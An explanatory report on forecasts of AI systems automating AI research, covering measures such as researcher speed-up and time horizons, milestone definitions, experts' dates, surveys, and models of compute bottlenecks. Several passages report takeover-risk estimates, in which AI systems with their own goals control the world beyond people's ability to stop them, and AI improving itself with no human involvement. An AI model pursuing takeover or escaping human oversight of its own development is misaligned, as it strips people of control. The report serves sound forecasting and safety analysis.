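# Forecasts of AI research productivity and of AI systems that do research on their own

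## What exactly do these forecasts predict?

Forecasts of automated AI research estimate when AI systems will do much, and eventually all, of the work of building better AI systems. In most of these forecasts, AI tools first make human researchers several times more productive (tenfold is a common figure), then AI systems carry out research on their own, and then superintelligence follows, meaning an AI system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Forecasters' dates differ by decades, partly because they disagree about the technology and partly because people use one word for different events or quote one number as if it measured something else.

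### How a laboratory builds a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, follow roughly the same steps each time. Researchers start with ideas, such as a change to the training data or a guess about why the last model failed at some kind of problem. They choose which ideas to test, write the code, collect the data, run the experiment across many chips while watching for failures, and analyse the results, which suggest further ideas. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, use this list to ask which steps AI could take over. They note that existing tests of AI systems mostly cover the software engineering and provide little evidence about the choice of ideas.

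*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes a typical month at an AI company, in which one big training run uses most of the chips and the research teams share the rest. Individual researchers debug ideas in miniature runs. Each team tries its better ideas in about one small run a week, and the ideas that do well go through larger tests until a few enter the big run. When that run ends, the company evaluates the new model on benchmarks (standard sets of problems) and checks it for dangerous abilities before release.

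Two terms recur in nearly every forecast. Experiment compute is the computing power that researchers use to test ideas, not to train the final model. Research taste is skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to master coding before research taste, because a developer can quickly check whether code works, but may need months to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing.

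### Researcher speed-up, pace of progress and autonomy

Researcher speed-up, which forecasters also call uplift, is how many times faster human researchers would have to work without AI to match what they now do with it. The cleanest way to measure such a gain is to hold the task fixed. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, did this in a pilot described in its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. This compares two AI models, so the speed-up over working with no AI would presumably be larger.

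Outside an experiment, the task does not stay fixed, so a speed-up is harder to interpret. People with AI tools take on work they would never have done by hand, some of it barely worth doing. For this reason, METR (2026), in a survey of AI use at work, asked separately about the gain in speed and the gain in value to the respondent's team or leadership. Counts of output are similarly misleading. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates that this corresponds to a researcher speed-up of about 2.8 times, if coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else. Not all of his colleagues share his view.

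The pace of progress is the rate at which AI capabilities improve, expressed as a multiple of an earlier rate. It can rise for reasons unrelated to AI assistance, such as buying more chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore forecast something narrower, the AI R&D progress multiplier. They imagine the same company with and without AI help, with no significant increase in compute in either case, and ask how many weeks the company would need without AI to make the progress it makes in one week with AI. If it would need five weeks, the multiplier is 5. A claim that "progress has doubled" could therefore mean that progress is twice as fast as last year or twice as fast as it would be at the same company without AI.

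Autonomy is the share of research that AI does without human direction. Chan and colleagues describe a range from an AI system that only suggests hypotheses to teams of AI systems that carry out every step of the research. The share of a company's code that AI writes is a poor measure of autonomy, since a person may have chosen the question, specified the program and judged the result.

The three quantities can differ widely. In a hypothetical laboratory, researchers can prepare 50 experiments a month and the chips can run 100. The laboratory then gives everyone an AI assistant that writes the code and drafts the analysis, so the researchers work ten times as fast and can prepare 500 experiments a month. The researcher speed-up is ten, but the chips can still run only 100 experiments, so the laboratory tests twice as many ideas as before. If its models improve in proportion to the number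 of ideas tested, the pace of progress doubles. The assistant takes five of the 100 experiments, all routine, from question to conclusion by itself, so autonomy is 5%. People still choose the questions and interpret the results for the rest. A real laboratory might do somewhat better than double its pace of progress, because it could run the most promising 100 of the 500 experiments.

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that an AI system that speeds up coding about a hundredfold would speed up progress only about fivefold, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish and argue about what to try next.

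Anthropic provided a real case in the autumn of 2026. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main findings. Staff who used the most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Benchmark scores had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Human researchers remained in control. However, the twelvefold figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap between 12 and 1.9 is due to bottlenecks and how much to employees overrating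 their own productivity.

### The units of measurement

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a company trains its next model with three times as much compute, and its new methods need only half as much compute to reach the same result, effective compute grows sixfold. Forecasters like the unit because it measures compute and algorithmic progress on one scale. They can ask how much effective compute a milestone requires and then estimate when a company will have it.

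A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of success rate against task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses the chosen rate. In early 2026, when Chan and colleagues wrote, the leading model had an 80% horizon of 1 hour and 10 minutes, meaning it succeeded at about four in five tasks that take an expert coder that long. The horizon refers to the human's time, and the AI system may need only a few minutes for such a task or may run for much longer.

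It is less clear what a horizon of a month or a year would mean. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast by Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo offers what he considers the natural reading, which is that an employer does better to hire a person for coding tasks much longer than the horizon and to use the model for much shorter ones. On that reading, a system that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals never becomes infinite, so Kokotajlo expects the growth to steepen at some point. Testing that expectation is expensive, because METR has to build ever longer tasks and pay people to complete them. METR's capability update of November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that measurement is becoming more difficult as the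 models improve.

A capabilities index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic keeps its own version (AECI), from which METR took the figure of 1.9. An index covers more kinds of work than a time horizon does, but its points have no everyday meaning. Analysts compare the index's slope, in points per year, with an earlier slope, but a doubled slope does not show that the models' usefulness grew twice as fast.

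### The milestones

The AI Futures Project attaches a test to each of its milestones. "Present day" in these tests means December 2025, when the group published them.

| Milestone | Plain meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | In a present-day company, AI alone, on 5% of the company's compute, codes as productively as the human coders would with no AI |
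| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | AI shows the research taste of a staff in which everyone is as skilled as the top researcher, on 1% of the compute, and also qualifies as an automated coder |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which takes in white-collar work generally | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
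| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task | AI could do those jobs at a level above the best human by twice the distance between the best human and the median professional |

The test for an automated coder compares AI alone with people alone. A company's AI could pass it and the company might still keep every engineer, because people and AI together may outperform either alone. Going from an automated coder to a superhuman AI researcher mostly requires better research taste, and how long that will take is one of the main disputes in the field.

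A further milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher, must be twice as far above the top researcher as the top researcher is above the median. The Project measures this distance in standard deviations, the usual statistical measure of spread. The forecasters imagine an endless supply of people drawn from the process that produced the company's researchers, ask how rare the AI's level of ability would be among them, and convert that rarity into standard deviations. If the top researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, the AI must be 6 above the top researcher, or 9 above the median. The definition is precise, but it is very hard to check whether an AI meets it because no human population contains such a person.

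Milestone names have also changed meaning. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland required a superhuman AI researcher to work 30 times as fast as the best human and to run in 30 times as many copies. The December version drops both requirements, so its dates for this milestone refer to a less demanding event than the April dates do.

Surveys and prediction markets mostly ask about something broader. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no settled definition, so the AI Futures Project largely avoids the term. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and human researchers checked, defines it as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about high-level machine intelligence, a stricter standard that requires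 unaided machines to outperform humans at every task. An automated coder would meet neither definition. As of April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder is mid-2028. A survey's date for high-level machine intelligence is not directly comparable, because it covers the whole range of human work rather than the coding staff of one company.

The wording of a survey question seems to affect forecasts by decades. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when to expect high-level machine intelligence and the full automation of labour, and the median answers were 2047 and 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, even though a machine that outdoes people at every task ought to be able to fill every occupation. Sarma and colleagues offer a partial explanation, that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But according to the AI Futures Project,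 the question asked when all occupations would become "fully automatable", which would not require deployment. Most of the gap therefore looks like a reaction to the phrasing. Sarma and colleagues add that even under a single definition, the way a surveyor frames the question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

### How to read a date

A median date is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will have happened. It is not necessarily the most likely year, and a headline that gives only the median doesn't show the spread around it, which can be very wide. In December 2025, Lifland's median for the automated coder was mid-2032, but he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by 2085, leaving a 10% chance that it would arrive later or never.

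Lifland's figures also differ from the output of his own model, which gave late 2030. He added more than a year, mainly to allow for mistakes he might not have noticed and possible shortages of training data. Forecasters call the adjusted version an "all-things-considered" view, and anyone quoting a forecast should say which version they are using.

Many forecasts are conditional. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave April 2028 as their median date for superintelligence, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100, assuming that a superhuman coder would exist in March 2027 and that training compute would not grow. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo expected an automated coder, a less demanding milestone than a superhuman coder, only in mid-2028, and Lifland in mid-2030. Quoting the April 2028 date without its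 assumptions would therefore place superintelligence before either man's median for automated coding.

Survey results are often stated "given arrival before 2100", which makes the median date earlier than it would be without that condition. Suppose a panel gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a median arrival date of 2050. The panel's probability of AGI by 2050 is then half of 70%, or 35%. Its unconditional median, the date by which the probability reaches 50%, is later in the century.

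Another common condition is that no company or government deliberately slows development. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for all frontier laboratories to slow down voluntarily. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not. If the companies did slow down, the late arrival of a predicted advance would not by itself refute a forecast that was conditional on no slowdown.

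## Who predicts what, and on what grounds?

The table lists the main predictions in date order, with a probability where the forecaster gave one. Among the groups in it, AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) polls a standing panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests).

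| Forecaster | Date of statement | Prediction | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leaders | May 2023 | AI exceeds expert skill in most fields | 2033 | "Conceivable" |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | September 2024 | Superintelligence | "A few thousand days" | "Possible" |
| 1,580 AI researchers, surveyed by AI Impacts | December 2024 | High-level machine intelligence | 2042 | 50% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 | None given |
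| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January 2025 | AGI | 2028–2030 | "Probably" |
| 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, surveyed by METR | August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast as in 2018–2024 | Before 2029 | 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Company target |
| FRI's expert panel | April–May 2026 | AGI, strictly defined | 2050 | 50%, if it arrives before 2100 |
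| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | AI trains a more powerful successor with no human involved | 2027; end of 2028 | 30%; 60% |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | November 2027 | About a third, if nobody slows down |

Clark's forecast and OpenAI's target are about AI research itself, and METR's survey is about the pace of progress. The other entries predict some form of very capable AI, but each uses its own definition, so their dates are not directly comparable.

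### Company leaders

OpenAI's leaders offered their ten-year figure in 2023 as a reason to start planning international oversight, but they did not derive it. Altman, the company's chief executive, was hardly more exact a year later, since two thousand days from his essay is March 2030 and four thousand is September 2035. His reason was that deep learning, the technique behind current AI, had kept improving predictably as companies put more resources into it.

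Several leaders brought their predicted dates forward in the winter of 2024–25. Hassabis went from "as soon as 10 years" in the autumn to three to five years in January, but by March he was again saying five to ten. The most likely cause of the general shift was OpenAI's success with reasoning models, which are trained on problems with checkable answers and learn from the attempts that succeed. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei's prediction from that January and Altman's remark that AGI would "probably get developed" before the end of President Trump's term. In an interview two months earlier, Amodei had said that anyone would get his date by eyeballing the rate of improvement. Elon Musk went furthest, calling it "100%" certain that an AI system would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030.

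The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* recounts a much more detailed case, made by Jack Clark. Most of his evidence is benchmark trends. On SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real faults in software projects, the best success rate rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. On an Anthropic test of how much models can speed up a small training program, the average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach four times. Clark also thinks that most AI research is unglamorous engineering, such as scaling up, debugging and adjusting settings, and that models already do this well. He concedes that no AI system has yet come up with anything like the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

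Clark's forecast depends heavily on whether he is right about the work. Herbie Bradley, an AI researcher, replies that models seem likely to take over the tasks of junior research scientists, but not research taste or long-term planning of a research agenda. Clark's own evidence partly supports Bradley. PostTrainBench is the benchmark closest to the event Clark predicts, because it tests how well AI systems can turn raw models into useful assistants. The best systems scored only about half as high as the versions people had built. Clark's condition of "no human involved" is also strict. A laboratory where AI did nearly everything but a few people still chose the direction would not meet it, however fast the research went.

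OpenAI's date of March 2028 is a goal. Altman announced it in October 2025, along with the goal of an automated research intern by September 2026, and said that OpenAI might not succeed. Outsiders can infer from the date what OpenAI is trying to do and roughly how hard it thinks the job is, but not how likely it thinks success is.

### Christiano and the forecasts of November 2026

Paul Christiano helped invent the method of training chatbots on human ratings, ran safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Speaking as a private citizen in an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the same year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers take no precautions that would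 slow them down.

Christiano (2026) uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with goals of their own decide what happens on Earth and people can no longer stop them. In the text of his Hinton Lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he says that any number for the risk is a subjective opinion, because he has no quantitative model and no set of similar past events to consult.

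In his second lecture, Christiano does give an argument for expecting rapid progress, reported in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). In October 2026 AI systems produced a surge of mathematical results that, in his view, surpassed the previous decade's advances. He argues that something similar could happen in machine learning because it resembles mathematics. He grants that machine learning is messier and more dependent on compute, but companies also put far more money and attention into automating it.

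The comparison is weakest on compute. A mathematician can check a proof with modest resources, whereas most ideas in machine learning need an experiment, which can't run until chips are available. The surge in mathematics is good evidence that AI's technical reasoning can improve abruptly, but weaker evidence that a laboratory could test the resulting ideas at the same speed.

Other forecasters reacted that month to METR's findings at Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in that investigation, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a "naive" extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation assumes that faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, without interruption. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project now expect a superhuman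 AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, puts the chance of that below 50%, though not far below, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than as a possibility.

Forecasts of danger are easy to confuse with forecasts of dates. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him as adding that nobody knows how to estimate it. Christiano's 10% is for a takeover, which some or all people might survive, and it covers one year rather than ten.

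### The doubters

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence, because text contains too little about how the physical world behaves. In 2022 he said that no language model would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because everyone knows this but no text explains it. Within a year, GPT-4 answered a question about this correctly. This weakens his argument about text, but it does not show how well a language model can handle a laboratory, a factory or anything else that it has to learn by acting.

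Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. His reason was that the AI agents of the time could not keep learning from their work as a new employee does, and he expected that and several other defects to take years to fix. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that language models fail unpredictably on problems unlike those in their training data, and that reliable reasoning will require combining them with explicit symbols and rules. Marcus's objection applies most directly to automated research, because a research problem worth solving is by definition somewhat unlike earlier ones.

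The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, gives an unusually wide range for someone close to that group. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He bases the early dates on the exponential growth of AI time horizons. His reasons for later dates include a shortage of compute from about 2028 and the possibility that AI is harder to improve near the top of the human range, where there is less training data. He calls self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his thinking. Nobody has observed how research progresses when there is far more talent than compute, so he thinks self-improvement could stall or become extremely fast.

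### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has repeated its survey since 2016. The main question concerns high-level machine intelligence. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the series, gives the year in which researchers expected the probability to reach 50%:

| Survey round | Date for high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
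| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

The largest shift came between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. In the 2024 round, the forecast for the full automation of labour was 2098, still decades later than the forecast for high-level machine intelligence.

In another question in the series, respondents judge how likely an argument about the feedback loop is to be broadly correct. The argument is that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, improvements in AI would speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and in less than five years this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. The 2023 round drew 2,778 researchers, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that a majority of those who answered this question gave the argument about an even chance or better.

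Many researchers outside the frontier companies therefore take an intelligence explosion seriously, at least as an argument. But the question doesn't specify when AI might do nearly all research, so a respondent who expects that in 2080 can agree with the argument as readily as one who expects it in 2028.

The survey has a narrow base. For the 2024 round, the organisers invited researchers who had published in 2023 at any of six leading venues. They wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. They think their sample under-represents staff at frontier companies, which now publish less at those venues. They published the results in September 2026, 21 months after the fieldwork.

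The technology outlet Cybernews ran a more recent but far smaller poll of 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26.2% of them thought AI could already improve itself recursively, with a system helping to create a better version of itself that can continue the process with little human intervention. Another 21.4% expected this within two years, 35% expected it in three to 25 years, and 2.9% said it would never happen. On AGI, 22.3% thought it already existed, and 52.4% said reaching it would require a fundamental breakthrough.

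### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

FRI started its panel in 2025. Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes regular surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists, with the general public as a comparison. The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, reports that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. In the rapid scenario, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks, outcompetes every human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. Experts who doubted this scenario told FRI that large systems take longer than four or five years to change, and that speeding up one part of the economy would expose bottlenecks elsewhere.

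A reader of the launch post objected that the post misreports the result, because FRI had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. An expert who felt certain that progress would be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, and would then answer 20% while giving the rapid scenario almost no chance. The 23% is therefore a poor substitute for a probability.

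The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* has newer figures, from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Together, the experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance of such agreement by 2050. Under FRI's demanding definition, AGI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

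The same survey asked when an AI system would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The median expert also expected a horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. On the expert medians, the horizon would more than double in eight months, then take more than three years to slightly more than double again. The two medians may come from different people, but the typical expert seems to have expected growth to slow sharply after 2026.

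The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran an earlier survey, in November and December 2025, on the idea that AI might speed up its own development. The results it highlighted concern possible signs of this, such as coding scores and the size of companies. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score on a hard programming benchmark of 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, and FRI concluded that its experts were substantially underestimating progress. One commenter pointed out that 33% meant five problems out of 15. Earlier models had together solved three of the 15, so the advance was smaller than it looks from the percentages.

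In the same survey, FRI asked when three companies with no more than five full-time employees each would be worth at least $10 billion apiece. The median expert gave this a 50% chance by the end of 2032, but only 5% by the end of 2027. This question bears more directly on AI autonomy, since such companies would presumably rely on AI for most of their work.

### METR's survey on acceleration

Working with FRI, METR asked its eight experts and ten superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration in AI progress is. This was defined as effective compute growing by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If effective compute grew twelvefold a year over those six years, it grew about three-millionfold in total, and it would have to grow at least that much again in two years.

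Effective compute includes hardware, so a laboratory could in principle meet the threshold by buying chips. Both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to accelerate significantly. If anything sped up, they expected it would most likely be progress in the techniques companies apply after a model's main training.

METR then asked how the answers would change if AI systems outperformed human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' went only from 20% to 20.5%. Strong results on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would have changed both groups' forecasts little, since many participants already expected AI to master it by 2027. A consensus among a panel of experts that AI could replace human researchers would have changed them more. In that case, the experts thought a threefold acceleration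 more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

METR calls the results suggestive, and the exact percentages may be less reliable than that. With eight experts, the median is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth answers when ranked, so it can move if one person changes their answer. METR chose the experts for their experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and says they do not represent AI experts in general.

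### Why do company staff expect it sooner?

Clark thinks AI will more likely than not build its own successor by the end of 2028. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed put high-level machine intelligence at 2042. Much of the difference must come from the definitions, since Clark's system has to be good at one kind of work, while the survey's has to beat people at every task, including physical ones. Within the survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the forecast by 56 years, four times the gap between Clark's date and 2042.

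The age of the data also matters. AI Impacts' respondents answered in December 2024, before any of the 2026 models that Clark relies on came out. Their date was already five years earlier than the one from the 2023 round. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, two-thirds of the researchers said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. That poll was small and defined AGI more loosely, so it cannot replace a new round of the larger survey. But it does suggest that published researchers would give a date well before 2042 if AI Impacts asked them today.

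Private information seems to explain some of what remains. METR's investigators saw scores for three internal Anthropic models that were better than any public model, and they interviewed the people who build them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.) *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) says that the report changed the minds of experts who had thought such acceleration was further off. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, mainly because of the report's public version.

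However, Mowshowitz asks why anyone needed METR for this when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. He says outsiders had much of the information but did not believe it. The published report is redacted and may not persuade many more of them. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic who complains that the report "is missing too much".

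Doubt about AI companies' forecasts is understandable, because a company that wants investors to pay for data centres gains if they think superintelligence is near. But a company can also have incentives to understate its progress. Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of its progress, and it plans to have stricter security and internal monitoring in place by then. In August 2026 it said it did not believe its models had reached this point. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has since crossed the threshold. Anthropic has been more cautious in public than the outside investigators, stating in its filing for a share offering only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

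Some of the most alarming forecasts also come from people arguing against the companies' commercial interests. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano wants laboratories to stop working on better algorithms "right now". Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that its staff sincerely fear what they are building and that executives sound calmer in the press than in private. According to *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), company leaders have recently been only a little too optimistic, while superforecasters and the public expected much slower progress than occurred. Commercial interest probably affects which results a company publishes and how it describes them, but it doesn't convincingly explain most of the gap in dates.

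The independent forecasters have interests too. METR depends on companies for access, and Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. Critics quoted by Mother Jones doubt that an organisation in this position can act as a check on the company. In this case, at least, METR's conclusion went further than Anthropic's.

Self-selection is harder to rule out. People who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to join a frontier company or a non-profit that studies the danger, where they work with others who agree. Mother Jones describes the AI safety community as a small world and notes that Cotra and Christiano are married. Agreement within such a group is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters, particularly when several members rely on the same evidence, as Cotra and the AI Futures Project both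 did with METR's report. The wider surveys also have selection problems. Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited did not reply, and FRI recruited people policymakers would be likely to consult, which may favour established figures.

In its survey, METR presented the same hypothetical evidence to AI specialists and to superforecasters with no special connection to the field. When both groups assumed that AI could outperform people at month-long research projects, their median probabilities for a threefold acceleration were only 2.5 percentage points apart. They remained far apart on the consequences. The experts' median was above 18% for every extreme event on METR's list, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or a halving of world energy use within a year, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration did not close that gap.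 The survey had only eighteen participants, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that AI specialists and other forecasters disagree less about whether AI could speed up research than about what would happen to the world if it did.

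## How much faster would AI improve if its researchers worked ten times faster?

On common assumptions, AI would improve about twice as fast. The researchers would still have the same chips for experiments, and much of AI's progress comes from training on more compute, which faster researchers would not provide. Defensible assumptions give estimates from 1.4 to more than 3 times as fast, depending heavily on how far human effort can make up for a shortage of experiments.

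### What a tenfold speed-up requires

If a researcher spends half her time coding and an AI system takes over all of it, she finishes the same work in half the time. More generally, if AI removes a share *a* of her working time, her speed-up is at most 1/(1 − *a*). Removing three-quarters of the work gives a fourfold speed-up, and a tenfold speed-up requires removing 90%. Any time she spends instructing the AI or checking its results reduces the speed-up.

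This ceiling applies only if she keeps the same mix of work. For example, she might divide her time equally between two lines of research, where AI makes the first 20 times as fast but doesn't help with the second. If she keeps producing equal amounts of both, her speed-up is 1.9. If the two are equally valuable and she drops the second, her speed-up could approach 20, minus whatever she loses as the good ideas in the first line run out.

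Kwa's estimate of a 2.8-fold speed-up at Anthropic allows for some switching of this kind. His formula takes the eightfold rise in code output and raises it to the power of coding's former share of working time, which was one half. If AI helped only with coding, code output would have to grow a hundredfold for the formula to give a tenfold speed-up. Kwa calculates that making the non-coding work just 1.3 times as productive would increase the speed-up from 2.8 to 3.2.

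He also considers the opposite extreme, in which code is useful only in fixed proportion to a researcher's other work. Even with instant coding, researchers could then at most double their other work, so they could use at most twice as much code. The eightfold rise in code rules out this extreme unless most of the new code is padding or barely useful.

*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (2024), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, defines what it means for an AI system to speed up AI research labour tenfold. The system must be as useful to an AI company for making more powerful AI as having its employees run ten times faster. The company may spend as much on running the AI as it spends on salaries, and it gets a reasonable time, such as six months, to adapt. The comparison is with employees who have only the AI tools that were public in January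 2023. Greenblatt guesses that such a system would seem about as smart as a median engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic, but much faster and more knowledgeable, and somewhat less reliable.

One reader pointed out that this definition leaves it unclear whether AI speeds up a company's staff when it generates training data and grades answers in quantities no staff could handle. Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees do or typically would do. AI could therefore accelerate progress by mass-producing training material without making any researcher faster, and a conversion from researcher speed-up to AI progress would miss this effect.

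### From the researchers to the laboratory

Suppose a company's training compute doubles twice in a year, and better algorithms add another two doublings of effective compute. If the researchers start finding algorithmic improvements twice as fast, algorithms contribute four doublings a year instead of two. Training compute still contributes two, so the total rises from four doublings to six, and overall progress is 1.5 times as fast.

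How much faster researchers would speed up algorithmic progress is harder to know, because they also need experiment compute. Economists often describe such cases with a Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power that reflects its importance. If labour has the power α and experiment compute stays on its usual path, a researcher speed-up of *u* multiplies the rate of algorithmic progress by *u*^α. With *s* as the share of effective-compute growth that comes from algorithms, the whole conversion is

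pace = *s* × *u*^α + (1 − *s*)

If α is 0.5, making researchers ten times faster multiplies algorithmic progress by √10, or about 3.2. If *s* is also 0.5, overall progress is about 2.1 times as fast (0.5 × 3.2 + 0.5).

In this model, extra labour can always make up for missing compute, though at a worsening rate. If researchers worked a hundred times faster, algorithmic progress would still be ten times as fast on the same chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a more general function that adds the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input replaces the other. An elasticity of 1 gives Cobb-Douglas. Above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, while below 1 they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back progress however plentiful the other is.

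With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, making researchers *u* times faster speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1/(0.5/*u* + 0.5). The same formula applies to a single researcher who spends half her time waiting for chips, if AI doesn't shorten the wait. If researchers work ten times faster, algorithmic progress is only 1.8 times as fast and overall AI progress 1.4 times as fast. Even infinitely fast researchers could only double the pace of algorithmic progress.

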